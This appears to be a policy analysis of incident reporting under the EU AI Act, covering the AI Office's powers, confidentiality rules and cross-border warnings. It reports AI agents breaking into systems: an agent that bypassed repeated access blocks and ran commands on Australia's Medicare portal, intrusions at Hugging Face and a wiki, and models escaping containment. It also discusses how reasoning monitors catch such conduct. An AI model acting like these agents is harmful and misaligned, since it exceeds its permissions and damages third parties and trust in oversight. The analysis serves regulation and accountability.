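Suppose the pump software fails only in Chile, and the Californian company traces the flood to its model. The Portuguese waterworks that use the same model notice nothing. It is unclear whether the company has to tell the AI Office.

Neither Article 55 nor the definition of a serious incident specifies where the harm must occur. Only the fundamental-rights category has an obvious link to Europe, since it requires a breach of Union law. Harm outside the Union is arguably reportable because the duty attaches to the company for selling the model in the Union, and the model that flooded a Chilean town also runs pumps in Portugal. The Code also directs signatories to look for incidents in the press and public databases, without limiting the search to European sources.

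A provider could also argue that it does not have to report. The Act exists mainly to protect people in the Union, and its definition of systemic risk refers to a significant impact on the Union market, which a flood in Chile has not yet had. The provider could cite the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, which according to Uuk concerned effects within the EU. The officials may only have been setting priorities, but a company's lawyers could take the questions as a sign that the Commission is less interested in harm elsewhere.

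The case for reporting is stronger, because the legislators knew how to limit reporting by location and didn't do so in Article 55. Article 73, which covers high-risk systems, ties each report to the member state where the incident occurred. If a high-risk system fails only in Chile, no authority would receive a report under that ordinary rule.

A case of this kind has already occurred, when an OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal. The government of the country where the harm occurs may well find out without the AI Office's help, but neighbouring governments may not. A report to the AI Office about a flood in Chile, for example, would be most useful to Peru.

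### Incidents that the provider does not notice

Under the Code, the reporting deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement in an incident, so a provider that never becomes aware never faces a deadline.

OpenAI's record in 2026 suggests that this will happen fairly often. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion into its own systems. The wiki's moderators were deleting pages in June, and the Nightingale Collective made the case public. In September other independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the more serious allegations. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems case and was in touch with the company, but had received no formal report.

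Better monitoring would help. One common method is to read the reasoning that a model writes out while it works. In the Hugging Face case, some of that reasoning apparently showed that the models recognised their actions as illegitimate, but Küsters argues that such passages are hard to find among millions of test runs.

For example, suppose a company carries out ten million runs and agents misbehave badly in 100 of them. A monitor catches all 100 but also flags one in every thousand innocent runs. Staff then have about 10,100 flags to review, and 99% of them are false alarms. After an attack, people can find the incriminating passage quickly because they know which run to look at.

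The wiki case may have more to do with what happens after an incident is detected than with detection itself. If employees knew for weeks, the company was aware in any ordinary sense of the word. If it sent no report to the AI Office, either someone decided that the incident didn't qualify or nobody raised the question. An employee who disagreed could have used the confidential whistleblower channel that the AI Office has run since November 2025.

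People outside the company have fewer options. The Act gives firms that build products on a model the right to complain to the AI Office about the model's provider, but a wiki moderator has no such right. Benton reports that Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, wants the Office to examine models itself and rely less on what companies choose to tell it. Michael McNamara, an Irish member, added that the Office needs more staff and money to match the danger.

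Even a victim that notices an attack immediately may not know which company to contact. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had broken in but not whose it was, despite having more AI expertise than almost any other company the agents could have attacked. A waterworks in Chile would have less chance of finding out. GovAI recommends requiring more reliable ways to trace an agent to the company behind it. The waterworks could then tell the provider that its model was involved, and the provider's reporting deadline would start to run from that day.

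## What the AI Office can do with a report

Suppose the Californian company traces the burst pumps in Portugal to its model and submits its initial report to the AI Office within two days. The AI Act does not prescribe what happens next. Article 55 does not oblige the Office to acknowledge the report, assess it within a set time or warn anyone about it.

Officials do read these reports. In September 2026, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about the measures they planned, according to The Next Web. A supervisor wants to know about those measures, but an official thinking about Chile would first ask whether the same failure could happen there.

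The Act has no severity scale to help with that judgment. An incident is either serious or not, and the Code's deadlines rank incidents only by the kind of harm. Nuclear regulators, by comparison, rate events on an international scale that runs up to 7.

Even a good scale of harm would be a poor guide to who needs a warning. A death caused by one badly installed system is among the most serious harms, but it gives Peru no reason to act. A break-in that did no damage may deserve a warning the same day if the agent is still running and many other companies have the weakness it exploited. In the pump case, the Office would need to find out whether the fault is in the model or in the Portuguese firm's software, and who else uses the model to control machinery.

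### Who else in the Union hears about it

Article 55 requires the provider to report to national authorities "as appropriate", so the provider makes the first decision about whether to notify Portugal's authorities. If it doesn't notify them, the article doesn't require the AI Office to forward the report.

The AI Office must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it acts on an alert from the Scientific Panel, and must also tell it about information requests, evaluations and corrective measures. It has no equivalent duty to tell the Board about incidents, so a report that leads to none of these steps may never reach the Board. The Board's meetings are also too far apart for urgent news, though officials can email each other in between. It met on 18 November 2026 and expects to meet again in early March, according to Uuk.

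Article 55 also leaves out ENISA, the Union's cybersecurity agency, and the national teams that respond to computer attacks. The AI Office can still call them, and it probably should call them first about stolen model weights or a runaway agent, because speed matters. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that advanced AI can produce working cyberattack tools in minutes or hours (Virkkunen, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*).

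### The Scientific Panel's alerts

The Commission appointed 60 independent experts to the Scientific Panel in June 2026 to advise on enforcing the Act. The Commission lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the panel's chair, and Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who both worked on the Code, among its members.

The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under the European Commission's *Article 90* if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The alert must describe the facts, give the panel's reasons and name a contact at the provider. For example, a flaw that had so far caused flooding only in a Chilean town could qualify if Portuguese waterworks used the same model, but not if the danger were confined to Chile.

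*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (European Commission, 2025) sets out the procedure. A simple majority of the panel's 60 members, at least 31, must vote for an alert. The Office then has two weeks to start using its powers or close the alert. If officials ask the panel for more information, the two weeks start when they receive it.

The Office therefore has a deadline for answering its own experts, but not for answering a company that reports a failing power grid. Two weeks would also be slow for a warning, especially when 60 people with other jobs must vote first. The procedure suits a danger that builds gradually, as when a series of test results suggests that a model is getting better at designing pathogens.

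The regulation does not routinely give the panel incident reports, so an expert who wanted to raise the alarm about an incident might have to rely on newspapers. If the panel needs information from a provider, the member leading the task must first win the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If it agrees, it can prepare a formal request to the provider, and only the lead member and two colleagues may read the reply.

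National authorities can also ask for the panel's help. A Portuguese official who couldn't tell whether the model or the pump software was at fault could request an expert opinion, and the Office would again have two weeks to decide whether to grant the request.

So far the panel has mostly helped the Office improve its questions. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models that had escaped their developers' control, and has since contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission's accounts of the October and November meetings mention no qualified alert.

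### From questions to withdrawal

When a report arrives, the Commission usually prefers to talk to the provider and does not have to use a formal power. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with providers as a "first tool of choice", with formal powers reserved for cases where discussion isn't enough.

The first formal power, in Article 91, is to request documents and information. The request must set a deadline for the reply, which the Commission chooses. It can cover much more than the incident report. Hennis points out that the Code requires signatories to consider near misses when they identify risks and when they decide whether to revise their safety framework or their report on a model. They should therefore have records of near misses that they never had to report, and the AI Office can ask for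 them.

The Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a qualified alert. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Office may appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. In the pump case, evaluators could give the model the same sensor readings. If it made the same mistake again, that would be the best available evidence that the flaw is general.

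The AI Office may find it difficult in practice to get access to models. In the months before August 2026, the Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some leading ones, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. They have since gained the power to insist.

The third power is to request corrective measures, up to removing the model from the market. Under SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* (2024), the Commission may request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as technical documentation and authorised representatives, but not Article 55. For an incident, the Commission would have to rely on Article 93's other two options. It can request steps to reduce a risk, but only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk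 at Union level. It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and the article doesn't attach that condition to this option.

Both measures are hard to use in the first week after an incident. The milder one needs an evaluation, which takes time, and the drastic one would also cut off every hospital and bank that uses the model safely.

None of the measures is a warning to other countries. The closest alternative would be for the company to warn its own customers, wherever they are. The Commission could secure this without a full evaluation if the company offered it during a structured dialogue under the Act, since the Commission can make such commitments legally binding. A Chilean waterworks that bought directly from the company would then get a warning even if the Commission had not contacted Chile's government. A waterworks that bought its software from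 a local firm would depend on that firm to pass the warning on.

All of this is backed by fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million sets the maximum only for companies with turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion.

Published accounts disagree about these limits. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% or €7.5 million, for companies that ignore information requests or refuse access. But Article 101 applies the 3% ceiling to those failures too, and The Next Web also says the ceiling covers incomplete information. The lower figures seem to come from Article 99, which deals with other parts of the Act. The 7% figure in *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Dunya News, also seems to come from Article 99, where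 it is the maximum for banned uses of AI.

### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. They were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received a request, according to Borak (2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Virkkunen later confirmed to Reuters that these included Chinese companies.

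The Commission has not published the list of recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some developers because it had already been in close contact with them. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. According to Constantin, one question was whether the models run in environments they can't break out of.

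By then OpenAI had known for 34 days that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. The Office had no formal powers for the first 12 of those days, so legislators are partly responsible for the delay. But the Office's August requests were also a general survey of safety practices at dozens of companies.

The Office asked about particular incidents later, after the panel's meeting in October. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had escaped containment, and about what they had changed since. According to Uuk, the Commission also wanted to know about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. These are the right questions, and the answers could show whether the summer's incidents had a common cause. But the Office asked them at least eleven weeks after OpenAI identified its models as the intruders, which is quick for a decision about a fine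 but far too late for a warning.

The Commission appears to have used only the first of its powers so far. In November three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, urged EU leaders in an open letter to follow up with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also want the EU to be able to check what companies tell it, because the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations.

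Fines may not come for some time. Christoph's closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the Union's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's duties taking effect, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The Commission also faces political pressure. When it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

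### Who would answer at night

Sources give different staff counts for the AI Office, but all are small. The Next Web reported in July 2026 that the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites slightly different figures from a Commission official: 145 people in the whole Office on 30 July, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The August requests went to more than 30 companies, so the safety team had about one person for each company's replies.

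The AI Office may gain staff. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported on 31 July that the Office was expanding by 38 people, but Soares describes the increase as a proposal that depends on the Union's 2027 budget. Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

The Act does not require the Office to have staff on duty outside working hours. If the Californian company sends its report at five o'clock on a Friday afternoon, it is two o'clock on Saturday morning in Brussels. If nobody opens the report until nine on Monday, it will have gone unread for 55 hours, longer than the two days the company had to write it.

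Keeping one desk staffed at all times takes five or six people, because a year has 8,760 hours and an official works perhaps 1,600 of them after holidays, illness and training. Two desks, one for a technical expert and one for someone with the authority to send a warning, would need about eleven people. That is nearly a third of the unit that The Next Web counted, and the staff on duty would have nothing to do on most nights.

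An on-call rota would be far cheaper. Six trained officials could take weekly turns carrying the duty phone, while an established emergency centre elsewhere in the Commission took the first call. But the official on duty would need permission to act. If sending a warning required a director's signature and a legal opinion, it would still have to wait until after the weekend. A list of contacts abroad and a warning text that lawyers had cleared in advance would probably help more than ten extra staff.

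### Fines and candour

The Office that receives a company's incident report can also fine the company for the incident. A company that expects its report to be used as evidence will have it written by lawyers, who are likely to leave information out. On this view, the Office will learn less than a neutral body would.

The best evidence for this objection comes from aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The American aviation regulator, the FAA, then set up a confidential reporting programme, but doubted that pilots would speak freely to an agency that could take away their licences. So since 1976 NASA, which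 has no power over pilots, has collected the reports and removed the names. The FAA usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days.

The reply is that AI companies have already had the chance to be open voluntarily, and it hasn't worked very well. The AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic first volunteered insufficient. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that Brussels had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion "from a corporate blog". A neutral body that relied on voluntary reports might have learned even less.

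But the power to fine hasn't produced openness either. OpenAI's leadership knew about the German wiki for weeks and kept it quiet while dealing with the aftermath of Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. For at least part of that time, the Commission could have fined the company for breaching its duties. OpenAI seems to have regarded the episode as a research finding rather than a security incident, and the threat of fines does little if the people who know about an incident don't think the rule applies.

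Hennis finds the case more encouraging, arguing that OpenAI reported the wiki incident, though it may not have had to, partly because the Code promises that a report is no admission of wrongdoing. The Next Web also says the September report was about the wiki, but Euractiv later wrote that OpenAI had not reported that incident. Even if OpenAI did report it, the Commission has not said when the report arrived or which provision OpenAI filed it under, so the case is weak evidence that the Code's promise leads to prompt reports.

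Regulators can, to some extent, make reporting compulsory and still get candid reports. In 2001 Denmark required pilots and air traffic controllers to report incidents, protected those who reported from punishment, and kept penalties for those who did not. Its air traffic control service received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. EU aviation law now takes a similar approach. Staff must report certain events within 72 hours, and the authorities generally may not punish an honest mistake that they know about only from the report. Gross negligence and wilful misconduct are exceptions.

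The comparison is limited because the Danish rules protected individuals who feared for their jobs, whereas systemic-risk providers are companies concerned about legal liability and their share price. Removing names wouldn't help much either, because so few companies build these models that any expert could guess which one was involved.

The Commission could encourage companies to report their mistakes without a new law, because Article 101 allows it to impose fines but doesn't require it to. It could announce that it will not normally fine a company for a mistake the company reports promptly and in full, but will punish late, missing or misleading reports severely. Companies would then risk more by hiding an embarrassing mistake than by reporting it. The promise would not cover deliberate or reckless conduct.

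Such a promise would bind only the Commission. A prosecutor in Santiago or an injured customer's lawyer in California could still use a company's report against it, so a company that expected its report to reach other countries might still write cautiously. A short alert that describes the danger but omits the company's mistakes would give it less reason for caution.

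## What confidentiality law lets the AI Office tell other countries

It matters how a prosecutor in Santiago might use a company's report only if the AI Office may share information from it. Most of the law on such sharing is in *Article 78* of the EU AI Act, the confidentiality rule that covers incident reports.

The rule does not make everything in a report confidential. For example, the name of a publicly sold model remains public when a company reports it to the AI Office.

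### What the Office has to protect

Article 78(1) binds the Commission, the national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act. They must protect business secrets, including source code; the Act's own inspections, investigations and audits; public and national security; criminal and administrative proceedings; and classified information. The list begins with "in particular", so it isn't complete. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the 2026 amendments did not change the wording of Article 78(1).

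One incident report can involve several of these interests. In the pump case, the hidden instructions that the Californian company gives its model are a business secret. The sensor readings that make the model burst a pipe are a security risk, because somebody could use them to attack another town's water supply. And if the Commission is considering a fine, its notes on the company's answers are part of an investigation that early disclosure could undermine.

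A company does not make the final decision on whether its information is secret. Gauci, in *Secrecy Without Oversight*, argues that Article 78 favours companies, because a firm can often obstruct a regulator just by asserting that something is a trade secret. But Gauci also describes a February 2025 ruling that weakens this tactic. Dun & Bradstreet Austria had refused to explain how it scored people's creditworthiness, and the EU's Court of Justice held that an authority or a court, rather than the company, decides whether such information deserves protection. The case was about data protection, but the same reasoning should apply to an incident report that a company has marked confidential.

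Paragraph 2 allows authorities to request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and using their powers. In the final text this limit applies to requests, though Gauci treats it as a limit on disclosure. It could still hinder a warning. If the Office asked the Californian company where else its model runs pumps, the company might reply that European regulators don't need to know about South America. The Office could answer that it can't tell a bad installation from a bad model without knowing whether the fault has turned up elsewhere. That is a good argument for asking about failures abroad, but a weaker one for demanding a list of the customers who most need the warning, those who have had no trouble.

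The same paragraph requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. The Office may therefore no longer have the data on an old incident when a foreign government asks about it.

Paragraph 3 deals with AI that police, border, immigration and asylum authorities use, such as facial recognition. It doesn't cover the pump software. If disclosure would jeopardise security, the Commission must first consult the national authority that supplied the information in confidence and the body that used the system, but neither can veto the disclosure. The equivalent clause in the Cyber Resilience Act, the Union's law on the security of connected products, is stricter. It requires the national authority's prior agreement, according to the text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

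### Warnings across borders

A Chilean official would hope to rely on paragraph 4. It provides that the secrecy rules in the first three paragraphs do not affect the authorities' rights or obligations on exchanging information and on "the dissemination of warnings, including in the context of cross-border cooperation". It does not specify whether that cooperation extends to countries outside the EU.

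The drafters probably had only the Union's internal borders in mind. Recital 167, which explains Article 78, describes the aim as cooperation between authorities "on Union and national level". The Act also contains many internal warning duties that the clause could preserve. For instance, a national authority that finds a non-compliant AI system in use beyond its own territory must inform the Commission and the other member states. Finally, paragraph 5 requires a confidentiality arrangement before confidential information can go to a non-member state. That requirement would have little effect if paragraph 4 let the Office send such information to any government as a warning.

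The wording favours the wider reading. Provisions of the Act that are limited to member states usually name them, as Articles 79, 80 and 82 do, and paragraph 4 has no such limit. The phrase about cross-border cooperation also looks deliberate, because the matching clause in the Cyber Resilience Act protects warnings without it. Algolia's *Article 70*, an earlier draft of the rule, already has the clause on warnings next to the clause on foreign regulators. The drafters probably meant the first for short warnings to whoever needs them and the second for fuller exchanges with regulators that have promised secrecy. Confidentiality arrangements would then still have a purpose, because a warning can be given while revealing very few secrets.

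The wider reading is better, but it helps Chile less than it seems to. Paragraph 4 preserves existing rights and obligations but creates none, so the Office's right to warn a foreign government must come from elsewhere. Articles 88 to 94, which set out the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, contain no express right or duty to give such a warning. That leaves the Office's general task of helping the Commission cooperate with non-member states. This task is enough for sharing information that isn't secret, because officials need no special power to do that. It is a weak basis for a warning that reveals a business secret, and no court appears to have ruled on the point.

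### Sharing with a foreign regulator

The Office can share the details under paragraph 5, which allows the Commission and the member states to exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" that have agreed to protect it through a confidentiality arrangement. The exchange must also be necessary and respect the Union's international and trade agreements. The paragraph uses the word "may", so the Office can decline to share even when these conditions are met.

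The arrangement has to guarantee "an adequate level of confidentiality", which the Act doesn't define. A sensible test would consider who in the foreign authority will read the report, what happens to someone who leaks it, and whether a court order or an information request could force its disclosure. Lawyers in Brussels would want to know, for example, how Chile's transparency law treats documents from foreign governments. They are unlikely to settle that in the two days after a flood, so the arrangement has to exist beforehand. An arrangement the Union signed for another field, such as medicines, won't help unless its terms also cover AI.

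It is also unclear who counts as a regulatory authority. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Their staff would probably understand an incident report better than anyone else in government, but many of these institutes don't regulate. The UK's AI Security Institute, for instance, has no power to fine a company or order it to withdraw a model. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) recommends giving such institutes formal mandates for crises, which most evidently don't have yet, on top of their advisory and monitoring work.

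On a strict reading, paragraph 5 excludes institutes that are not regulators. A company that objected to sharing would point out that the same legislators used a wider term a few months later in the Cyber Resilience Act, which allows exchanges with the "relevant authorities" of non-member states. The Commission could reply that paragraph 5 is meant to get information, under a promise of secrecy, to the public body that deals with the danger, and that an institute can keep that promise as well as a regulator can. I am not confident that a court would accept this argument, and the Office shouldn't rely on it.

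Governments that plan on the strict reading can still include the institutes. They can have a ministry or regulator sign the arrangement and name the institute as its technical adviser, on the same terms. The Act doesn't require the foreign regulator to regulate AI, so Chile's water regulator would qualify more easily than a laboratory of AI specialists.

### Countries without an arrangement

If Chile has no confidentiality arrangement, the Office can't use paragraph 5 to share confidential information with it. The Office can still send whatever isn't confidential and, on the wider reading of paragraph 4, a warning with a minimum of confidential detail. How much it can send depends on whether the incident itself is a secret. The company may well argue that it is, because hardly anyone knows that its model burst the pumps and its share price may fall when people find out.

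Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the Union's two main treaties, also forbids officials to disclose information covered by professional secrecy, even after they have left their jobs. Paragraph 4 can't override this, because a treaty outranks an ordinary law such as the AI Act.

Under EU case law, professional secrecy covers information if only a limited number of people know it, its disclosure is liable to cause serious harm, and the interest at stake objectively deserves protection. The Court of First Instance, now the General Court, set out this test in a 2006 judgment, after Bank Austria tried to stop the Commission from publishing details of a cartel to which the bank had belonged. The court held that a company's interest in hiding the details of its own offence did not deserve protection.

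The Californian company would meet the condition about limited knowledge and probably the one about harm. It should fail the last condition, at least for the bare fact that its model can burst pumps, because a court is unlikely to respect a commercial interest in keeping other waterworks ignorant of a danger. But the company has a legitimate interest in hiding the details of how the model works from competitors.

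In 1973 Stanley Adams, an executive at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, gave the Commission evidence of illegal trading practices. The Commission later gave Roche copies of documents that helped the company identify him as the informant. Swiss police arrested Adams, and his wife killed herself while he was in custody. In 1985 the Court of Justice held the Commission liable for half of his losses. An engineer who uses the AI Office's whistleblower channel would face a similar danger if a foreign government received a document that revealed the engineer's identity.

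Chile, on the other hand, would struggle to sue anyone over a warning it never received. Disclosing too much is therefore legally riskier for an official than staying silent, and this probably discourages warnings more than the wording of Article 78 does.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission disclose information that a company claims is secret if the information isn't really secret or there is an "overriding interest" in disclosing it. The company first gets a week to object. If it objects, the Commission can issue a reasoned decision to disclose, but must then wait at least another week before doing so. This procedure applies only after the Commission has opened proceedings that could lead to a fine. The regulation also lets the Commission issue an urgent order keeping a model off the market before it opens any proceedings,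 but provides no urgent procedure for disclosure.

### Personal data, classified information and public access

An incident report may contain the names of injured people, an engineer's email address or a user's conversations with a chatbot. The Union's institutions have their own data protection law, Regulation (EU) 2018/1725, which the amended AI Act leaves unchanged, according to the text on EUR-Lex. The Commission can send personal data to a non-member state if it has found that the country protects such data adequately, or if suitable safeguards are in place. There are narrow exceptions, for instance to protect someone's life. Removing the names is nearly always simpler, since the recipient can usually learn from an incident without knowing who was hurt.

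The 2026 amendments added another limit for the AI systems that the Office supervises itself. The Office may use information it collects about these systems under its investigative powers only for the purposes of the Act. This limit does not cover incident reports, which arrive under a different article, but it does cover the findings of a later inspection. A company could argue that protecting Chileans is not a purpose of the Act.

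Only a public authority can classify information, so a company can't classify its own report by marking it "secret". A file would most likely become classified because a member state's intelligence service added something to it, such as who it thinks carried out an attack. Under the Commission's security rules, a foreign government normally needs a separate security agreement or arrangement to receive classified information, and the authority that created the information must consent. A confidentiality arrangement under paragraph 5 does not replace either condition. Officials who want to warn Chile should keep the classified part in a separate document from the start.

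Any EU citizen or resident can request Commission documents under Regulation (EC) 1049/2001. The Chilean government has no such right, although the Commission may choose to answer it. The Commission has 15 working days to reply. It can refuse where disclosure would harm public security, a company's commercial interests or an investigation, or it might release only a redacted page or two. Courts have let it presume that its files in competition investigations should stay closed, and it would probably claim the same for incident reports.

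The Office must publish some of its decisions on the AI systems it supervises, including the companies' names and any penalties, while protecting business secrets. Any government can read the published decisions, but the incident may be months old by then.

### Consent from the provider

In competition cases, companies often agree to let authorities share their confidential information. When two large firms merge, authorities in Brussels, Washington and elsewhere may all have to approve the deal. Professional secrecy stops the Commission from showing the firms' documents to US authorities, so the firms sign a waiver, a letter consenting to the exchange of information between named authorities. The documents otherwise stay secret, including from competitors and the public.

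A procedural waiver lets authorities compare timetables and plan their next steps, while a full waiver lets them discuss the evidence and exchange documents. Cartel members that confess to several authorities in the hope of leniency also sign waivers. An agreement in force since December 2014 lets the Commission and the Swiss competition authority exchange certain evidence without a waiver from the company. Under paragraph 5 of Article 78, an arrangement likewise takes the place of consent.

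The AI Act does not prevent the Office from asking companies to waive confidentiality. The Californian company could, on the day it reports the burst pumps, let the Office pass its account of the failure to the water authorities of Chile and Peru, solely to prevent more floods. The Commission publishes model waivers for mergers, and a similar one for AI incidents would spare the company's lawyers from drafting their own during an emergency.

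A company can consent only to the disclosure of its own information. The Portuguese waterworks can agree to share the maps of its pipes, but only the firm that wrote the pump software can agree to share the code. No provider can waive the protection of other people's personal data, an investigation or national security.

Providers also have less reason to sign than merging firms. Merging firms want several approvals quickly, and authorities that can talk to each other are less likely to make contradictory demands. A provider with a failing model gets no approval in return, and it may face lawsuits in every country where the failure becomes known. It might still sign if it had customers in Chile, because a second flood would harm it more than an embarrassing letter. The Commission could make consent more likely by announcing that it will count prompt consent in a company's favour when it sets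 a fine.

The company can also tell other countries directly, because Article 78 restricts what authorities do with the information they obtain and leaves a company free to talk about its own model. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for leading AI developers, notes that a developer may voluntarily brief a government agency on emerging threats or early findings from its own tests. For a country without an arrangement, this may be the quickest way to get the details, but it depends on the company being willing to share them.

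### What may leave the Union

The Office would have to divide the report on the burst pumps into parts before sending any of it abroad, because different rules apply to different parts.

| Information | Foreign governments that may receive it |
|---|---|
| Public facts; the model's name, the kind of failure, the harm in general terms and a precaution | Any |
| Business secrets, such as source code, detailed logs and most of the root-cause analysis | Those whose regulator has a confidentiality arrangement, or those to which the owner of the secret has consented |
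| Instructions for repeating an attack; details of a running investigation | Those whose regulator has a confidentiality arrangement, if sharing would not endanger security or the case |
| Personal data | Those that meet the data protection rules for transfers; otherwise the Office must remove it |
| Classified information | Those with a security agreement or arrangement, if the authority that created it consents |
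| Sensitive operational data from police, border, immigration and asylum authorities | None |

The Office should never hold the police data in the last row, because paragraph 3 excludes it even from exchanges within the Union. Some items in a report belong in more than one row. For example, the chain of events, one of the nine items on act legal's list, might begin with a software update that raised the water pressure. The Office could tell anyone about the update, but it would need consent or an arrangement to share the exact messages that the software then sent to the model.

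Without an arrangement or the company's consent, Chile can count on receiving only the information in the first row. That is enough for a warning, since it covers the product, the failure and what to do about it. The company is most likely to contest sharing the model's name, which would reveal whose product failed if the incident isn't yet public. The Office would then have to argue that the company's interest in hiding that its product failed doesn't deserve protection while other towns are running the same pumps.

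## Channels from the AI Office to other governments

Even when the law allows a warning, someone has to send it and someone has to receive it. In September 2026 the Australian government learned from an email to a public inbox that an AI agent had broken into one of its websites. The company behind the agent had known about the break-in for about a month.

### The Medicare portal

Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and publishes spending figures on a website called the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into that site. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament, describes an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent had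 first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

On the Medicare site, the agent discovered that it could run commands on the server by typing them into the public reporting page, without logging in. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records, other personal information or login details. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* adds that the agent had bypassed repeated access blocks to get in.

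| Date in eastern Australia, 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the break-in |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness; the agency informs the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cybersecurity |
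| 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticises the delay in public |

Most of these dates come from Information Age. The contacts with the Signals Directorate and with OpenAI come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that summarises reporting by the Guardian and others. The post dates the break-in to 18 June, which is the same moment in universal time, and reports that an OpenAI model reached four Australian government systems that month.

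About twelve weeks passed between the break-in and the email. For nearly eight of them, OpenAI hadn't noticed the break-in. It found the case only when it reviewed old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face intrusion. Information Age puts the number of runs in the billions. The remaining 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI has said that it wanted to finish its investigation before sending the agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The Code addresses this kind of delay by requiring an early report, even if incomplete, but signatories owe that report to the AI Office, and no comparable commitment covered the Australian government.

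The Australian side then added a delay of more than a week. OpenAI had reported the matter as a "security vulnerability" to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there would expect reports of security flaws and had little reason to expect that an agent had already exploited one. The Signals Directorate runs a 24-hour hotline, and a call there would probably have saved most of that week. OpenAI also missed a chance to mention the breach in person. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, and according to Bot Mutiny's summary, Marles said that Altman did not bring it up.

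ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Albanese said OpenAI had taken too long. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and offered to help the country work out how developers and governments should disclose such incidents. A week later, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome data breach rules, according to Chronicle.lu's *OpenAI, Anthropic Tell Australia They Would Welcome Data Breach Rules* (2026).

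Australia may soon have its own duty to report AI incidents. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but did not publish the review's findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the third recommendation, that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". This wording is much weaker than "require" in the post's title. New AI laws planned from 2027 may include such a duty, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026).

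### Whether the AI Office knew first

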